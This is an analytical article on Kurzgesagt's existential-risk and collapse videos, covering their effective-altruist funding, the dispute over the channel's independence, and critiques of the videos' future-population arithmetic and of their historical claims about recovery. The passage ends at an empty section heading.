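# Kurzgesagt's videos on civilizational collapse and existential risk

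## The videos, their makers and their funders

Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell is the YouTube channel of a Munich animation studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in July 2013, shortly after he graduated from the city's university of applied sciences. It publishes animated explanations of science, history and philosophy, most of them around ten minutes long, with Steve Taylor as the English narrator. Dettmer started it as a spare-time project, and ten years later about seventy people were working on it. The English channel now has about 25.8 million subscribers, and sister channels carry the videos in eight other languages. Its most popular video, a March 2020 explainer on the coronavirus, has more than 89 million views.

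Kurzgesagt says in *A little about us* that it wants to encourage a "science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview" and that it thinks a utopian future is possible. In 2019 the studio deleted two videos from 2015, on addiction and on the European refugee crisis, and admitted that experts had not always checked its early scripts. In *Let's create together!*, a page for prospective sponsors, it now promises expert checks and a list of sources for every video.

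Since 2022, the channel has repeatedly made videos about whether humanity will last. The dates below come from TheTVDB's *All Seasons*, a catalogue of the channel's episodes.

| Date | Video | Question | Kurzgesagt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future | When will the last human be born, and how many people will there ever be? | Almost everyone who will ever live is still to come, if humanity survives the next few centuries or millennia. |
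| 16 August 2022 | Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse? | Could industrial society fall as Rome did? | It could, but the survivors would probably rebuild. |
| 18 October 2022 | What Happens if a Supervolcano Blows Up? | How big can an eruption get? | The largest release tens of times the power of all nuclear weapons combined. |
| 2 July 2023 | The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear | Where is biotechnology heading? | It may defeat the deadliest diseases and also produce viruses more dangerous than nuclear bombs. |
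| 22 August 2023 | How A Nuclear War Will Start – Minute by Minute | How would a president decide whether to retaliate? | The president alone would decide, with only a few minutes to do it. |
| 20 February 2024 | What Happens AFTER Nuclear War? | What comes after the explosions? | A nuclear winter might kill billions and bring down civilization. |
| 6 August 2024 | A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention? | Could a machine end human dominance of Earth? | Artificial superintelligence may do so. |
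| 5 November 2024 | The Most Insane Weapon You Never Heard About | What was Project Sundial? | It was a Cold War plan for a bomb so large that nobody would have needed to drop it on a target. |

Kurzgesagt's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* is best dated to 16 August 2022, because it came out on the same day as the book it promoted. At least one listing gives 15 August, probably because of a time zone difference.

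### Terms

In the collapse video, Kurzgesagt defines a civilization as a complex society with specialized labour, social classes and ruling institutions. Some viewers objected that this leaves out societies without hierarchies. A civilization collapses when it loses its ruling institutions and much of its technology. In a global collapse, industrial society would be lost everywhere. Recovery means that the survivors return to an industrial society, however long that takes.

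A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2002 paper, and the philosopher Toby Ord brought it to a wider public in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Both also count a permanent dystopia, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if no one died in setting it up and industry kept running. Kurzgesagt's collapse video deals with the narrower danger that people die out or never manage to rebuild.

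A nuclear war that starved a billion people would be a global catastrophe. If industrial society disappeared everywhere as a result, it would also be a global collapse. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors' descendants achieved over the following centuries, which is why much in these videos depends on the prospects for recovery.

Two more terms come from the videos' funders. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may still be unborn. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most with a given amount of time and money. Many effective altruists focus on malaria or farm animals and have no special interest in the distant future, but the sponsors of "The Last Human" and of the collapse video came from the longtermist part of the movement.

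### Who paid

The largest documented sums came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It agreed to three contracts with Kurzgesagt, worth about €6.67 million in total.

The contract of December 2021 was for €2,413,800 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives its purpose as translating existing videos and making new ones on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". The contract of March 2022, for €2,658,344, supported short videos for platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Only some of these would cover the same topics, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* (2022). A later contract, which Open Philanthropy lists as "Video Production (2023)", provided €1,600,000 for more videos on effective altruism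 and the long-run future. Open Philanthropy filed it under its work to grow the community of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks.

The euro amounts are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Open Philanthropy gave two dollar values for the December 2021 contract at different times, $2,855,224 and $2,649,936, for the same number of euros. The March 2022 contract sometimes appears as €2.97 million, but that figure is in dollars.

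In *The Last Human on Earth*, Kurzgesagt names Open Philanthropy as the sponsor of its 2022 video *The Last Human* and explains that it shares the funder's interest in humanity's far future. The video's description also refers viewers to an article on longtermism by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, sponsored the collapse video. The video's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022), opens with a link to his book *What We Owe the Future* and thanks him for his support. The video ends by promoting the book and showing a large "Effective Altruism" banner.

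The Gates Foundation has a longer history with the studio and a different interest. The foundation's *Kurzgesagt* (2015) records a grant of $570,000 over 49 months to promote funding for global health research through digital storytelling. The foundation made another grant in 2025, which Kurzgesagt describes as support for free and independently produced educational videos, without stating the amount. The studio's other institutional partners include the European Union, the UN's environment programme, the Templeton Foundation and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which worked with it on a video about a nuclear strike on a city.

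### The independence dispute

In December 2022 a YouTuber known as The Hated One published a video accusing Kurzgesagt of spreading propaganda for billionaire sponsors who had in effect bought the channel. He estimated that billionaires' funds had given it $7 million, twice the $3.5 million he thought it had ever received from supporters on Patreon, a crowdfunding site. His total is close to the combined value of the two Open Philanthropy contracts then in existence and the 2015 Gates grant, which is between $6.2 and $6.4 million depending on the conversion used. His comparison with Patreon is much weaker, because viewers supported the studio mainly through its shop.

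Kurzgesagt replied in January 2023 that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers, through merchandise, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24% from sponsorships and grants, including commercial ones. It also said that it does all its research in-house and that all its contracts rule out editorial influence by sponsors or donors. In March 2023 it published a video with figures for the previous eight years. According to Video Highlight's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, a machine-made summary of that video, 40% of income came from the shop, 13% from advertising, 9% from Patreon, 5% from Open Philanthropy and 3% from Gates organisations.

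These numbers are good evidence that the studio did not owe its existence to billionaires, but poor evidence of the contracts' effect once they began. Open Philanthropy's money started in December 2021, so the average for 2020 to 2022 includes almost two years without any of it, and the eight-year average includes about seven. The 5% figure also seems low given the size of the contracts. The two agreed with Open Philanthropy by the end of 2022 totaled €5.07 million, which would be 5% of eight years' income only if the studio had taken in about €100 million. More probably, part of the money had not arrived yet.

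Kurzgesagt invites sponsors to cover the production costs of a whole video, so a sponsor can pay for all of a particular video even if the studio earns most of its money from posters and mugs. Each source's share of the studio's income therefore reveals little about who funded any one video.

Kurzgesagt said in its January statement that the Open Philanthropy funds went on translations and TikTok content. According to Video Highlight's summary, the March video described them as money for specific projects such as new language channels. These accounts are true but incomplete. In a text that Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed before publication, Open Philanthropy names new videos about effective altruism and the long-run future as a purpose of the December 2021 contract, and "The Last Human" carries the sponsor's name.

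The studio says sponsors may suggest a topic area but have no say in the details or conclusions. If so, Open Philanthropy could pay for more videos about the long-term future without controlling what they say. That is still influence, and the funder's share of the studio's income doesn't measure it, but it is much less influence than The Hated One alleged. Kurzgesagt was interested in the subject before the contracts. Its 2020 calendar, released in November 2019, was about the future of humanity and the next 10,000 years of space exploration. A funder could therefore have chosen the channel because the two already agreed.

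Income from viewers brings its own incentives. On 8 August 2024, two days after the AI video, the studio launched a limited "Survival Kit For The Future", jokingly advertising it as a defence against "the impending AI takeover".

### What is known of their effect

The only hard figures on what any of these videos led people to do come from a comment that Bella, of 80,000 Hours, posted on 4 July 2022 under Lizka's *Kurzgesagt* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared "The Last Human". After six days and 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to the 80,000 Hours article on longtermism, and 85 of them had joined its newsletter. That is roughly one click for every 1,340 views and one subscriber for every 49,000. Bella put the share of clickers who subscribed at 2.24%, but the raw counts give 2.7%. Both are below the 4.2% she reported as the site's average.

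This count does not measure how many people the video convinced. Following the link meant leaving YouTube for a long article, which most viewers will not do even if they found the video persuasive. Some who did click may already have been longtermists. Nobody asked viewers what they believed before and after watching, or compared them with similar people who had not seen the video. The count is also early, since Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* had reached almost 13.9 million views by 2025.

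Comments are no better a guide. One reader of Lizka's post found those under the video inspiring, but another pointed out that very positive ones were rarer when sorted by newest. The collapse video drew 1.2 million views on its first day, and many of its most popular comments complained that it never answered the question in its title. One effective altruist watched it with friends who were new to the subject. The friends came away thinking that humanity would most likely recover from a collapse and that people should stop burning coal, which they had already believed, and they were confused about what longtermism was.

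More recent attempts to value this kind of outreach concern channels that specialise in AI safety. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a unit they call the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They multiply a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch (33% where they had no better figure), and then by three weights:

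- the importance of the audience, where 1 stands for a random member of the human population
- the fidelity of the message, which compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average one by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber
- the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1

Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes if spent on paying people the global average wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on YouTube advertising.

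This estimate depends mostly on the weights, which Abramovitch chose himself after watching the channels and talking to people. The inputs were also questionable. One creator on the list replied that his viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten and his costs by a factor of three, and that his short clips should have scored 389, not 18. Abramovitch stood by the costs. A reply on the same forum, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, rejects viewer-minutes as a measure if the aim is to get people to act.

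Assuming the default that viewers watch 33% of a video on average, the 13-minute "The Last Human" has had about a million hours of viewing. 80,000 Hours reported a similar total for its own film about the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress. The film cost about $160,000 and had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing by December 2025. The organisation did not know whether those hours had changed anyone's behaviour. Its staff guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website.

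## Future people and why extinction is treated as worse than collapse

### The calculation

In "The Last Human" (June 2022), Kurzgesagt opens by observing that every generation expects to witness the apocalypse, then asks viewers to consider that humanity may be near its beginning. About 117 billion people have lived in the 200,000 years since modern humans appeared, and roughly 7% of them are alive now. To estimate how many people could still be born, Kurzgesagt multiplies the number of future years by the number of births per year.

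| If humanity... | Multiplication | Births still to come |
|---|---|---|
| lasts as long as an average mammal species (1 million years) | 800,000 years × 125 million a year | 100 trillion (10¹⁴) |
| lasts as long as the longest-lived mammals (10 million years) | about 9.75 million years × 125 million a year | 1.2 quadrillion (1.2 × 10¹⁵) |
| settles the galaxy | 100 billion stars × 10 billion years × 100 million a year at each star | 100 octillion (10²⁹) |

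The 125 million births a year come from a 2019 UN projection for the end of this century. Kurzgesagt holds the number constant after that, while admitting that this is unlikely. The two shorter lifespans come from the fossil record of mammals and are only a loose guide, because humans could die out sooner through nuclear weapons or last longer by deflecting an asteroid. For the galactic total, Kurzgesagt assumes that each of 100 billion stars supports almost as many births as Earth will in 2100, for 10 billion years. The total is an estimate of how many people the galaxy has room for, and there is no evidence that they will ever exist.

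Kurzgesagt also gives a still larger figure, a tredecillion (10⁴²) potential lives. It started from an estimate that the galaxy could sustain 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years of living matter and allowed each person 10,000 kilograms of it for 100 years. But the 10,000 was supposed to be a ratio, the weight of supporting plants and animals per kilogram of human, so Kurzgesagt in effect counted each person as weighing one kilogram. At 60 kilograms each, the total is about sixty times smaller, though the argument doesn't depend on the difference.

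The video's main conclusion, that almost everyone who will ever live is still to come, would hold with far smaller numbers. At 125 million births a year, future births would overtake past ones after about 940 years and make up nine-tenths of the total after about 8,400. The conclusion can therefore hold despite large errors, provided humanity lasts for thousands of years and births stay near their present level.

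### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

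With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them leaves 80 million survivors. A war that kills everyone causes only about 1% more deaths, but it also prevents all future births, which number 100 trillion by Kurzgesagt's lowest estimate. If the survivors of the smaller war took 1,000 years to recover and had hardly any children until then, the delay would prevent 125 billion births, or about 0.1% of that total. People who count future lives therefore consider existential catastrophes far worse than other disasters.

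The collapse video is about Parfit's middle case, a war that kills 99% of people. Kurzgesagt cites history and the resources that would remain to argue that civilization could probably recover. Parfit's ranking depends on that being right. If the survivors had even a 1% chance of never recovering, the expected loss would be a trillion future births, more than a hundred times the number of people killed in the war. Someone who accepts this way of counting should fear such a war mainly because the collapse might be permanent.

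In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists reasons besides the loss of future births to think extinction worse than collapse: all art, science and philosophy would stop, every culture and family would end, and projects carried on for generations would never be finished. These losses don't grow with the estimated number of future people.

### Falling births

In the projection Kurzgesagt used, births fall from about 140 million a year in the early 2020s to 126 million in the late 2090s. The calculation takes the figure from one point in this decline and holds it constant for 800,000 years.

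Newer figures are lower still. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's summary of the UN's results, *Global Population to Peak This Century*, says the peak will probably come in the mid-2080s at 10.3 billion. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries they have fewer than the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

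Kurzgesagt's *SOUTH KOREA IS OVER* (2025) covers South Korea's fertility rate, which fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, the lowest ever recorded. At that rate, each generation is about a third the size of the one before.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears of what would happen if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would be about four-fifths as large as the last, so all future generations together would total about five times the births of one, or between 20 and 30 billion people. On this projection, at least four out of five people who will ever live have already been born, which contradicts Kurzgesagt's conclusion that most are yet to be born.

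Thorstad doubts that births will recover. Birth rates are falling even in the most fertile groups, whose children do not reliably have as many children as their parents did. Washing machines and disposable diapers made parenthood easier without stopping the decline. These are good reasons not to expect a rebound soon, but they are little help in predicting births in the year 5000. Over thousands of years, any fixed birth rate other than replacement will leave the planet either empty or overcrowded. But births would stay steady only if something kept them steady, and Kurzgesagt assumes steady births only to simplify the calculation.

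### Lasting risk

The totals also depend on humanity surviving. Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century was one in six. His estimate covered only that century, but if the same risk applied to every century, humanity would last six centuries on average, since the expected number of centuries is one divided by the risk. At 125 million births a year, that would mean 75 billion more births, fewer than there have been already. For humanity to last 800,000 years on average, the risk would have to be about 1 in 8,000 per century, less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate.

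Thorstad applies this correction to an estimate of 100 trillion future lives by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the same number as Kurzgesagt's. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the estimate falls to 40 billion. With a risk of 1% it falls to 1 trillion, and with 0.1% to 10 trillion.

He also argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about extinction risk is no reason to think reducing it is more valuable. Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, then this century and all later ones are together worth *v*/*r* on average. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the cut is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. The risk cancels out because a higher *r* makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter in the same proportion. Halving this century's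 risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

If later centuries are more valuable than this one, pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it. When value grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 50 centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century if it is 20%.

The natural reply is that the risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the risk were 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 8,000 in each century after that, the expected number of future births would be about 83 trillion, most of Kurzgesagt's total. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 for ten centuries before falling, the figure would be about 16 trillion. Thorstad accepts that surviving a short time of perils would be enormously valuable,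 but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect one.

Kurzgesagt's reason is that once people live throughout the solar system, only a catastrophe on that scale could kill them all. It says humanity might then be safe for billions of years, except from nearby supernovae or gamma-ray bursts. Thorstad agrees that living on other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord put the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Most of his one in six estimate for existential risk came from human inventions, above all engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which "The Last Human" leaves out. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with a virus could probably get it to Mars. Settlements light years apart might have years of warning, but they are millennia in the future, too late to make the time of perils short.

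Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner stronger. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad objects that the greatest dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety. He does not address the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks.

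His doubts would be decisive only if they showed that a lasting fall in risk was almost impossible. Someone who gives the 83-trillion case a 1% chance should expect at least 830 billion births, eleven times the constant-risk figure. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) starts from a possible future of 10⁵² people, a number so large that even a tiny chance of it accounts for most of the expected population. Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning because it lets the least likely scenarios determine the conclusion.

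The number of past births can also support a gloomy forecast. Scientific American explains the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. This gives a 50% chance that the 117 billion births so far are between 25% and 75% of the total. In that case, at 132 million births a year, the last human would be born in 295 to 2,659 years. On Kurzgesagt's lowest total, people alive today would be among the first 0.12% of humanity, an improbable coincidence if they are a random draw. The argument is a weak basis for a forecast because the earliest humans could have reasoned the same way and been badly wrong, and because it uses no evidence about actual dangers.

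### People who may never exist

Kurzgesagt calls the unborn the largest group of people and "the most disenfranchised". This description treats people who will exist and people who may never exist as one group. Those who will exist can suffer from what people do now, and few philosophers doubt that this matters. But if humanity dies out, the 100 trillion will never exist, and it is hard to see whom their absence has wronged, because someone who is never conceived has not lost anything, unlike a citizen without a vote.

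Jan Narveson defended this position in 1973, arguing that morality requires making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Johann Frick compares it to promising. People have reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises just so that they can keep them. If neutrality is correct, the 100 trillion future people don't count in the comparison between Parfit's two wars. This objection is more radical than those about births and risk, which only reduce the total. A philosopher who accepts neutrality can still think extinction is much worse than losing 99% of people, because of the projects and cultures that would end with it.

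Philosophers on the other side reply that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child certain to live in agony. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, a good life should presumably count in favour. John Broome has pointed out another difficulty with the view that creating people is neutral. If neutral means "exactly as good as not creating the child", then creating a child with a decent life and creating the same child with a wonderful one must be equally good, which is absurd.

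Adding up happy lives also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Neither side has an answer that satisfies the other, so the video's moral claim is much less certain than its arithmetic.

Critics also complain that talk of quadrillions of future people distracts from people who are suffering now. Thorstad notes that longtermism has drawn charitable money away from global health and poverty. Some people would think it morally wrong, not just misguided, to neglect those problems for the sake of the far future. This complaint applies only weakly to "The Last Human", which just asks viewers to share its translations. Reducing the risk of extinction can also be justified without counting future people. If the danger is anywhere near as great as Ord thinks,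 cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million people alive today, on average. Counting future people affects whether the effort is justified when the risk is tiny or reducing it is very expensive.

### What lay people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. They then asked people who had ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. They counted those who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

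Other participants saw altered versions, in which:

- the victims were zebras
- the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them
- a short text reminded them that survivors could go on to a long future
- humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long and far happier future

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
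|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. The reminder, which is close to the message of "The Last Human", doubled the share who agreed with him. This suggests that many people had not thought about the future, rather than that they had rejected its value. But a reminder can also hint at the answer that researchers want. The US and Oxford results are replications by the same team, and in the US the effect of sterilization fell just short of statistical significance.

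The public leans away from the view that creating new people is morally neutral. Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. The 183 Americans in an earlier part of the 2019 study were lukewarm about whether one more happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

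Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about priorities but did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad, somewhat fewer than the 78% of Americans in 2019. Americans ranked preventing it sixth among eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

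Coleman and colleagues also tried to change those priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should come first. Half of them had just answered the same question about the death of a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. The two groups then gave almost the same answers when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

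## Whether civilization would recover: history and surviving resources

If a war killed 99% of people, the harm to future generations would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. In "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" (August 2022), Kurzgesagt argues that they probably could, based on past disasters and on the skills, crops, books and fuel that would be left. The argument closely follows the collapse chapter of *What We Owe the Future* by MacAskill, who sponsored the video, so the book is not independent support for it. MacAskill's notes to the chapter contain several qualifications that Kurzgesagt left out.

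### The 340-year average

Kurzgesagt says that virtually all civilizations end, after 340 years on average, and calls collapse "the rule, not the exception". The *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* give the exact figure as 336 years. MacAskill credits it to a 2018 work by Stanaway and colleagues, but it almost certainly comes from Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk. *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations*, a blog post about Kemp's BBC chart, gives the same average.

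In *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?* (2019), the article that went with the chart, Kemp counts a society as a civilization if it had agriculture, several cities, military dominance in its region and a continuous political structure. He took his dates from two studies of empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, and from an informal crowd-sourced survey that he amended. The average therefore measures how long ancient political structures lasted, though a people, its language and its farming could continue long after those structures ended.

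Kemp has since compiled a larger dataset, covering more than 300 states over 5,000 years. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he puts their average lifespan at 326 years, ranging from four years to over a thousand. Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average. He says most states did not end in societal collapse, by which he means a rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. So 340 years is a reasonable average lifespan for a state, but it doesn't show that civilizations usually collapse.

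Kemp cites statistical work suggesting that an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. If the risk is constant, an average life of 340 years means a chance of about 0.3% a year, or 25% a century. This is the chance that a single state will end. Nobody can derive the chance of a global collapse from it, because there has never been one.

As the complaints about its title suggest, the video gives no probability of collapse. Kurzgesagt says only that the risks are "unnervingly high". The video does answer whether civilization could recover, and one viewer noticed that the studio had added "And Could We Recover?" to the title, apparently only for a short time.

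### Past disasters

Kurzgesagt's first piece of good news is that no collapse has ever derailed civilization worldwide. When Rome fell, the Aksumite Empire, Teotihuacan and the Byzantine Empire carried on. (Some viewers complained that the video mentions only European civilizations. That is wrong, though the others get a single sentence.)

Rome is a weak guide to a global collapse, which might leave no outsiders to take over or absorb the shock. David Manheim points out in *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* that Rome took over from Greece, and that the wider world economy absorbed the shock when Europe was in ruins after 1945 and when the Soviet bloc fell apart. Manheim also thinks that history understates how often societies fail, because neighbours conquered many weak states before they could collapse on their own. A commenter replied that invasions also caused many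 collapses and are now rarer, so the record could equally overstate the danger.

Kurzgesagt says that no pandemic, natural disaster or war has killed much more than 10% of humanity. Its closest example is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans and a tenth of all people. By one popular estimate in the notes to William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10%, though MacAskill warns that medieval death tolls and population figures are both very uncertain. The YouTube channel A Happier World, which made its own video of MacAskill's chapter, more cautiously puts the limit at 20%, but by either figure history has no example close to a 99% loss.

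The historical record could not contain a human extinction, however likely one had been, because nobody would have been left to record it. The absence of one is therefore weak evidence of safety. Disasters that killed 30% or 50% of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of any recorded case is real evidence that they are rare. But it is evidence about the dangers people faced before nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

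Europe's population recovered from the Black Death within two centuries, and the Industrial Revolution began about two centuries after that. Some economic historians even think the plague helped. It left more land for each survivor, and European wages more than doubled over the following century. But the plague left fields, barns and tools intact, whereas a nuclear war would destroy those as well as kill people. Sabin Roman (2023) argues in *Theories and Models* that the shocks people blame for collapses are usually of a kind the society had survived before. The Minoans had lived through earthquakes, and Rome had fought off barbarians for centuries. So a society that has survived a shock once may not survive it again, because it may have become more fragile.

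The atomic bomb killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city, yet by 1955 the population was 357,000, higher than either of the prewar figures in MacAskill's notes (255,000 and 343,000). Births alone can't explain this recovery, because the roughly 115,000 to 203,000 people left after subtracting the dead would have had to increase by 6% to 12% a year. Many of the new residents must have moved or returned from elsewhere in Japan. After a global collapse, there would be no undamaged country for new residents to come from. MacAskill also mentions that parts of Hiroshima were still in ruins years later, and that some of the services that restarted within days had been outside the blast area.

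Other places fared worse. The city of Rome did not regain its peak of a million inhabitants until the 1930s. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years. According to Kemp, the site and the land for hundreds of kilometres around it were empty little more than a century later, and nobody revived the city.

The video also omits the Bronze Age collapse, as does MacAskill's book. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite Empire fell, and Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. Kemp considers this network of trading states a miniature of the modern world. The collapse is a better precedent than Rome for failure that spreads between states, and omitting it makes the video's account of history too reassuring. Still, the disaster was regional, and new states eventually arose in the same lands.

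### Who suffered when states fell

Kurzgesagt says that collapse is rarely nice for individuals because knowledge is lost, living standards fall and violence rises. Kemp thinks this is often wrong, because most of the surviving records and monuments come from the rich, who had the most to lose. He calls this "the 1 per cent view of history". When Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up about four thousand years ago, a provincial governor had his tomb inscribed with the claim that people were eating their own children. Archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation, but have found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. A lament from the period contains more about poor men owning beds and tombs than about war or hunger.

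Kemp's modern example is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Somalia had also improved relative to its neighbours on most measures, though school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen. This is good evidence that a bad government can be worse than none, but weak evidence about a global collapse, because Somalis could still trade with functioning countries and get medicine from them. Taller skeletons, another sign that people were better off after an empire fell, may only mean that people caught fewer diseases when they lived further apart.

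Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to benefit people. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, who could feed themselves without the empire. More than half of humanity now lives in cities, and most people could not grow their own food. States could also use nuclear weapons as they collapse. In his 2019 article, Kemp compared civilization to a ladder whose rungs drop away behind the climber, so that a fall from high enough is fatal. Kurzgesagt agrees about the immediate effects. It says most people alive today would die if industrial farming stopped, but it is optimistic about their distant descendants.

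### The 99% case

Kurzgesagt notes that the world has a billion farm workers, so if 99% of people died, many of the 80 million survivors would almost certainly know how to produce food. If deaths fell evenly, 10 million survivors would be farm workers. But a war aimed at cities would spare more farmers, while a harvest failure could kill villagers who had no stored food. The table keeps the total at 80 million survivors and varies the death rate among farm workers.

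| Farm workers killed | Farm workers left | Other survivors | Others per farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 million | 30 million | 0.6 |
| 99% | 10 million | 70 million | 7 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 79 million | 79 |

Drawing on Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilization, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that one worker using good preindustrial methods could feed five other people. At that rate, 80 million people need about 13 million farmers. More than 3 million survivors would have to learn to farm in the even case, and more than 12 million in the worst case. Many survivors would know how to grow food in every case, as Kurzgesagt claims, but in the worst case they could not feed everyone else for long.

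Surviving farmers would have some time to teach others. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Rodriguez expects leftover supplies to sustain survivors for between one and ten years after a catastrophe that did not damage infrastructure. She also describes how the explorers of the Franklin expedition, who were fit and well supplied but lacked local knowledge, slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. A farmer who had to flee to another climate might know little more about surviving there than the explorers knew about surviving in the Arctic.

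Extinction would still be unlikely. Rodriguez thinks humanity would probably survive even the loss of 99.99% of people, and that the chance of extinction would pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. One of her calculations assumes that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, that chance rises to 45%. The calculation treats each group's fate as independent, which is too optimistic if a nuclear winter ruins harvests everywhere at once. Rodriguez did this research with guidance from MacAskill, so it is not an independent check on his book.

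MacAskill estimates that the world last had 80 million people around 2500 BC, when there were already cities and states. But he cites Matthew van der Merwe's caution that a child can be healthy at twenty kilograms, while an adult who shrank to that weight would die. People in 2500 BC had skills and institutions suited to their world, and survivors of a modern collapse might not. Population models also don't guarantee that numbers would recover after such a loss.

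### Crops, libraries and machines

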